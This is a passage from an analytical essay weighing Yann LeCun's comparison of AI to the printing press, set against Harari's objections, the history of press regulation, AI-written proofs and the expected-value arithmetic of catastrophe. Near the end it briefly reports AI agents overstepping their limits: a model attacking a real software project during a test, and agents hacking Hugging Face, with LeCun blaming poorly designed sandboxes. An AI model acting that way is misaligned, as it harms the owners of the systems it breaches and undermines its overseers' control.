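LeCun has used this history to argue against much milder measures. In 2023 he also compared AI licences to the police permits that communist Romania required from 1983 for owning a typewriter. Romania is arguably a closer parallel than the Ottoman Empire, because its government let people keep their typewriters and used the permits to trace what they typed.

LeCun made the case at greatest length in June 2026, in a speech at the United Nations for its Open Source Week. He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants made by a handful of companies in the United States and China. If those companies keep their models closed, he argued, they will narrow the range of cultures, languages and political opinions that people encounter. He then responded to those who want to limit access because criminals might use AI for cyberattacks or biological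 weapons, calling such dangers "very widely overstated" and drawing his comparison with the 15th-century printing press.

In the transcript that Belshaw published, LeCun says that people limited printing because "we can control" what it spreads. He almost certainly meant "can't", the wording in a press report, since nobody would restrict printing for fear of something they could already control. With either wording, the comparison is historically weak because serious controls on European printers came only in the 16th century. LeCun also had a project to promote. He was recruiting governments and companies for Project Tapestry, which lets them train a shared open model without handing over their data.

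At the VivaTech fair in Paris the same month, he attacked American restrictions on Fable and Mythos, two models from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic does not release its models' parameters, so this time he was objecting to limits on closed models as well as open ones.

LeCun accepts product regulation but objects to research regulation and to bans on open models. He told Fridman that engineers made jet engines reliable through decades of refinement, without first discovering a general principle of safety, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way. On this view, rules that stop people from building and testing models would also stop them from making better ones.

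LeCun also suspects that established companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. Fridman read out a joke by LeCun in which an engineer invents the ballpoint pen and the public panics about hate speech. A pencil magnate then warns that ink, unlike pencil, lasts forever, and says the government should license pen makers.

### What happened where printing was regulated

English history supports that suspicion. In 1557 Queen Mary granted the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal presses and destroy them. The Crown wanted help with censorship, and the guild wanted protection from rivals. Later rules capped the number of presses, and from 1662 an act of Parliament required printers to get a licence for each book before publishing it. The philosopher John Locke opposed renewing the act, complaining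 among other things that the Stationers' monopoly left scholars with bad and expensive editions of Latin authors. Parliament let the act lapse in 1695.

Yet English printing and science both grew under these rules. Isaac Newton's *Principia*, perhaps the most important scientific book of the century, came out in 1687 with its licence printed on the title page. Licensing certainly suppressed books and probably did more harm than good, but it did not turn England into an intellectual backwater. Other European states also censored books and granted printers monopolies, and Catholic rulers did so with the Church's encouragement. Nearly all the societies LeCun admires therefore restricted printing. The Ottoman Empire differed from them in how little its Muslims printed.

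England also kept regulating the press after 1695. The government stopped vetting most books before publication but still prosecuted authors and printers for libel, sedition and blasphemy. In 1710 Parliament passed a copyright act, which gave authors rights of their own and put time limits on the booksellers' claims. Newspapers multiplied, and printers set up in towns where the old rules had kept them out. This is a better precedent for LeCun than anything the sultans did, because he too would let anyone own the technology and have the law deal with how people use it. It is also a precedent for having rules, which Al Olama, LeCun's source on the calligraphers, also supports. Al Olama told the Fortune audience that governments should train their officials to regulate AI "in the most effective manner" and help workers who lose their jobs to retrain or retire early.

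## Is AI like the printing press?

In step 3 of his argument, LeCun claims that AI resembles printing in the way that matters, because it spreads knowledge and makes people smarter. Harari disputed this in the Le Point debate of May 2023. Grallet and Pons (2023) recorded the debate at length in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*.

### Harari's objections

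LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari, who had signed the open letter asking for a pause, replied that a knife can't decide which to do, whereas AI could take over decisions from people. He was also worried about mistakes. He said that nobody in the 20th century knew how to build a good industrial society, and that people learned only after Nazism, communism and two world wars had destroyed hundreds of millions of lives. Humanity survived those mistakes, he said, because its technology was too weak to kill everyone.

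LeCun answered that one could say the same of every technological revolution, and brought up printing. Harari accepted that printing had fuelled the Enlightenment, along with imperialism and the wars of religion. But he said it wasn't powerful enough "to totally destroy humanity", and he doubted humanity would survive a new round of religious wars fought with AI and nuclear bombs.

Harari can make this objection without disputing anything LeCun says about history. Even if the benefits of printing outweighed the wars it helped cause, printing could still be a poor guide to a technology that could do far more harm at worst. But his example is weaker than his point, because nuclear bombs could end a religious war that way without AI. His objection holds only if AI makes such a war more likely or more deadly, or is dangerous by itself.

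Harari also objected that AI does things no press could do: "Printing presses could not write books, radios could not write music, AI can." His example of a machine making decisions was Facebook. He said its managers set an algorithm to maximise traffic, and it learned that hate keeps people on the site, though nobody had programmed it to spread hate. LeCun replied that this was accurate around 2015 but that Facebook had since redesigned its feed. He said that when you deploy something, you measure the effects, "and if the effects are bad, you correct". He added that AI was now the solution, and told TIME that the share of hate speech Facebook took down automatically had risen from about 25 per cent to 95 per cent in roughly four years. Meta calculates that share from the posts it removes, so the figure excludes hate speech it misses.

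Harari doubted that anyone could reverse what Facebook's old feed had done, even if the company fixed it. He thought the feed had helped to elect Donald Trump in 2016, and a later fix could not undo the election. Correction works well for a fault that does limited damage before someone notices it.

Harari's remaining objection was that democracies need years or decades to understand a new technology. He saw evidence of this in LeCun's complaint that Facebook once asked democratic governments to define acceptable content and only France responded. Societies had decades to understand printing. The pope did not order printers to get approval for their books until about 65 years after Gutenberg started work.

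LeCun said a pause would help only if one assumed that a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute someone turned it on, an assumption he called "ridiculous". His objection applies to some supporters of a pause but not to Harari, who wanted time for voters and governments to catch up. But six months would hardly have been enough for that process, which takes decades. LeCun agreed that companies should deploy large AI systems slowly and "under the scrutiny of governments and the public". He also thought society would have time because people can adopt a technology only as fast as they learn to use it. He expected the disruption of jobs to take 10 or 15 years.

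### The case for the likeness

LeCun believes that AI will amplify human intelligence and so bring a new renaissance. Other researchers have worked out the comparison with print in more detail. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik et al., 2025), published in Science, argues that large models should be seen as tools that let people use what others have learned, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology in a blog post as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind through outward forms such as speech or diagrams. Writing and printing did this, and Shalizi (2025) thinks large language models do too, calling them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

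Language models are compared with markets because both compress information. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product and leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model compresses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns, which it can use to produce a summary or a new arrangement. Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from, and on the workers who rated its answers during training.

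This is close to LeCun's own view of language models. At a summit in India in February 2026, he called them "a more efficient way to access information" and compared them to the printing press, libraries and the internet (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*).

The paper supports LeCun's comparison better than his forecast. Farrell and colleagues say that earlier cultural technologies changed societies "for good and ill" and expect large models to do the same, but they do not predict that the good will outweigh the ill. They worry that a few owners could keep most of the gains, and that models trained to reproduce common patterns will work badly for people in unusual situations.

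### What AI produces and does

Harari's remark about presses that can't write books would be much weaker if large models only passed on what people already know, but by late 2026 that view of the models was hard to maintain. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what the proofs establish.

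The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Larger grids have more terms, but the determinant still has minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. The minus signs permit shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid in roughly *n*³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications could bring this down to a fixed power of *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that any such method needs at least

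exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant. A fixed power *n*ᵏ equals exp(k × log n), so for large enough grids the first expression is always bigger. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both come with versions that a computer program has checked line by line.

Mathematicians had built a research programme, geometric complexity theory, around a closely related question, but Aaronson notes that neither proof uses it. Both proofs seem to combine a new kind of compression with diagonalisation, a 19th-century method that he calls "the oldest trick in the book". On the same day, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas.

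The models learned mathematics from human papers and recombined old methods, as someone who shares Shalizi's view could point out. Most mathematicians do the same, and the models, unlike a printing press, have produced theorems that their owners didn't know.

LeCun has partly conceded this. In his June 2026 speech at the United Nations, he said that models invent things in coding and mathematics, but nowhere else. Iakovou, in *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*, reports his explanation that reasoning in those fields is a sequence of symbols, which language models handle well. He took the same position in Seoul in October, saying that in other fields AI reproduces knowledge people have already built up. In November, a mathematician using Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alexandr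 Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive makes an odd superintelligence.

LeCun has a point about superintelligence, but a machine doesn't have to drive a car to add to human knowledge. Mathematics and software are also large exceptions, since most of modern science and industry depends on them. He could use this to support his case, because a technology that discovers things may do more good than one that only copies them. But then he would be arguing that AI is better than printing, and printing would no longer be a close precedent.

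AI systems also act. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in October that a model had attacked a real software project during a test. LeCun had dismissed earlier incidents of this kind in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and he told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the people in charge for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments meant to contain such tests.

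LeCun may be right that better engineering would have prevented the incidents, but printing presses never had to be run in a sandbox to prevent harm. And if the agents caused harm while doing what people asked, they are more like the Facebook algorithm Harari describes than like a book.

In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". A model that proves a theorem doesn't refute this, since it can do so without wanting anything. But a system can do damage while carrying out someone else's goal, so whether it has motives of its own matters less than it might seem.

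### Persuasion and misinformation

Printing spread lies as well as knowledge, and LeCun told TIME in 2023 that society could live with AI doing the same. He said open models had been available for several years without anyone using them for disinformation on a massive scale. But the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so that record is a poor guide to what people could do with current ones.

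Harari worried more about misplaced trust than about crude lies. He described an assistant that serves you well 95 per cent of the time, so you stop reading newspapers and just ask it for the news. Every now and then, it pushes your politics in the direction its owners chose. He thought AI could do this far more effectively than social media's recommendation algorithms.

LeCun agreed that very bad things could happen if the people who design or control such assistants meant harm. His model for avoiding this was Wikipedia, which people trust because its contributors work hard to keep opinions in check, and he expected AI systems to need similar checking by many people. Such checking would make a slanted assistant easier to catch, but it would not help people whose government allowed them only a closed one.

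Unlike a printed pamphlet, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot can answer each person's objections as they come up. LeCun told Harari that people adapt, and that younger people, who grew up online, are more sceptical and harder to fool. Scepticism should protect people from crude lies, but it may do less against a chatbot that keeps answering their objections. Chatbots can also persuade people of things that are true.

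### From one precedent to a forecast

Even if AI were as much like printing as LeCun thinks, he would still have to infer step 5, the forecast about AI, from the verdict on printing.

The people who judge printing today are descendants of the survivors. Without printing, different people would have met and had children, so almost nobody now alive would exist. Calling printing a mistake therefore means wishing that you and everyone you know had never been born, and few people will do that however bad the 16th century was. LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines has the same difficulty. When he made it to TIME, the magazine's editor added that thousands of passengers had died before airliners became as safe as they are now.

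LeCun's verdict may still be right. Net benefit counts everyone, and far more people have lived since the wars of religion than died in them, so an impartial judge might well agree with him. But nobody would be left to judge an invention that wiped out humanity, so a record of favourable verdicts on past technologies can't show that such inventions are impossible.

LeCun's remark that hardly anyone would call printing a mistake also compares a Europe with printing to a Europe without it, but governments today are choosing between ways of handling AI. Someone can be glad of printing and still wish that judges had never had a manual for convicting witches. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, and that people had to work for a long time to establish them. People who approve of printing today are judging it together with those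 institutions.

LeCun could fairly say that he agrees, since he accepts rules for products and expects engineers to fix what goes wrong. He disagrees with supporters of research regulation about whether people should act before or after the harm appears, and judging printing favourably doesn't settle that question.

A single case is also a small sample. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for forecasting from a short record, the chance of another good outcome after s good outcomes in n cases is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With printing as the only case, that is 2/3. If LeCun added nine more technologies that turned out well, it would be 11/12, leaving a chance of about 8 per cent that the next one turns out badly. These numbers are not a forecast, because the formula treats all cases as alike and ignores everything else people know about AI, but they show that even ten successes would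 be weak evidence against a rare disaster.

Le Point's interviewers raised a different precedent, asking LeCun whether AI might need the same regulation as nuclear power. He answered that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. Building an AI system takes huge resources, he said, but anyone can use it afterwards, and people design AI to make humans smarter rather than to kill.

The first reason is a real difference, but it doesn't make AI safer. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because few groups can get the materials. If anyone can use a powerful AI system, anyone can misuse it, and officials will find it harder to stop them. The second reason is an argument against treating AI purely as a weapon, but it leaves open the question about nuclear power, which engineers design to be useful and governments license anyway. Gutenberg's press also contributed to wars, though he didn't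 design it for that purpose.

Harari replied that whether people design AI to make citizens smarter or to control them "depends on the country". LeCun expected countries that use AI to control citizens to fall behind, as he believes the Ottoman Empire did. Harari called this wishful thinking because Nazi Germany led the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and in 1940 it defeated France although France and Britain together had the stronger economies.

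### A small chance of an enormous loss

The size of the worst case matters because a forecast of net benefit is an average over everything that might happen. Take some invented numbers. Suppose AI has a 90 per cent chance of doing good worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth −30, which could stand for something like the wars of religion. The average is

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−30) = +6.

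On these numbers, LeCun is right to go ahead even though the possible harm is three times as large as the possible good. Now move one percentage point from the good outcome to a catastrophe worth −1,000:

0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × (−30) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −4.1.

AI still does good 89 per cent of the time, but the average is now negative. With these values, the average turns negative once the chance of catastrophe passes about 0.6 per cent.

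The example doesn't automatically favour restrictions, because they have drawbacks too. A rule might halve the good outcome to +5 and remove the chance of catastrophe completely. The average would then be +1.5, which is better than −4.1 but worse than +6. Such a rule is worth having only if the chance of catastrophe without it is above roughly 0.45 per cent. A rule that halved the good outcome without reducing the danger would make things worse, and LeCun suspects that many proposed rules would do this.

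LeCun conceded to TIME in 2023 that, for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He called that belief "a big jump" and said there was certainly no existential risk "with current AI systems". Forlini has since reported that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are both deeply concerned.

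LeCun told TIME that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which he thinks evolution gave to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he said, are clever but have no desire to dominate anybody. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also believes engineers can hard-wire guardrails into a system so that it can't produce an output that breaks them.

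These are reasons to think the danger is small, but they don't make it zero. An AI system with no wish for power could still do great harm while pursuing a goal that someone specified badly or chose maliciously. Gradual progress would give people more warning, but that would help only if they acted on it. The hard-wired guardrails belong to a kind of system that LeCun wants to build. He told TIME that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so it is hard to know whether one will be safe.
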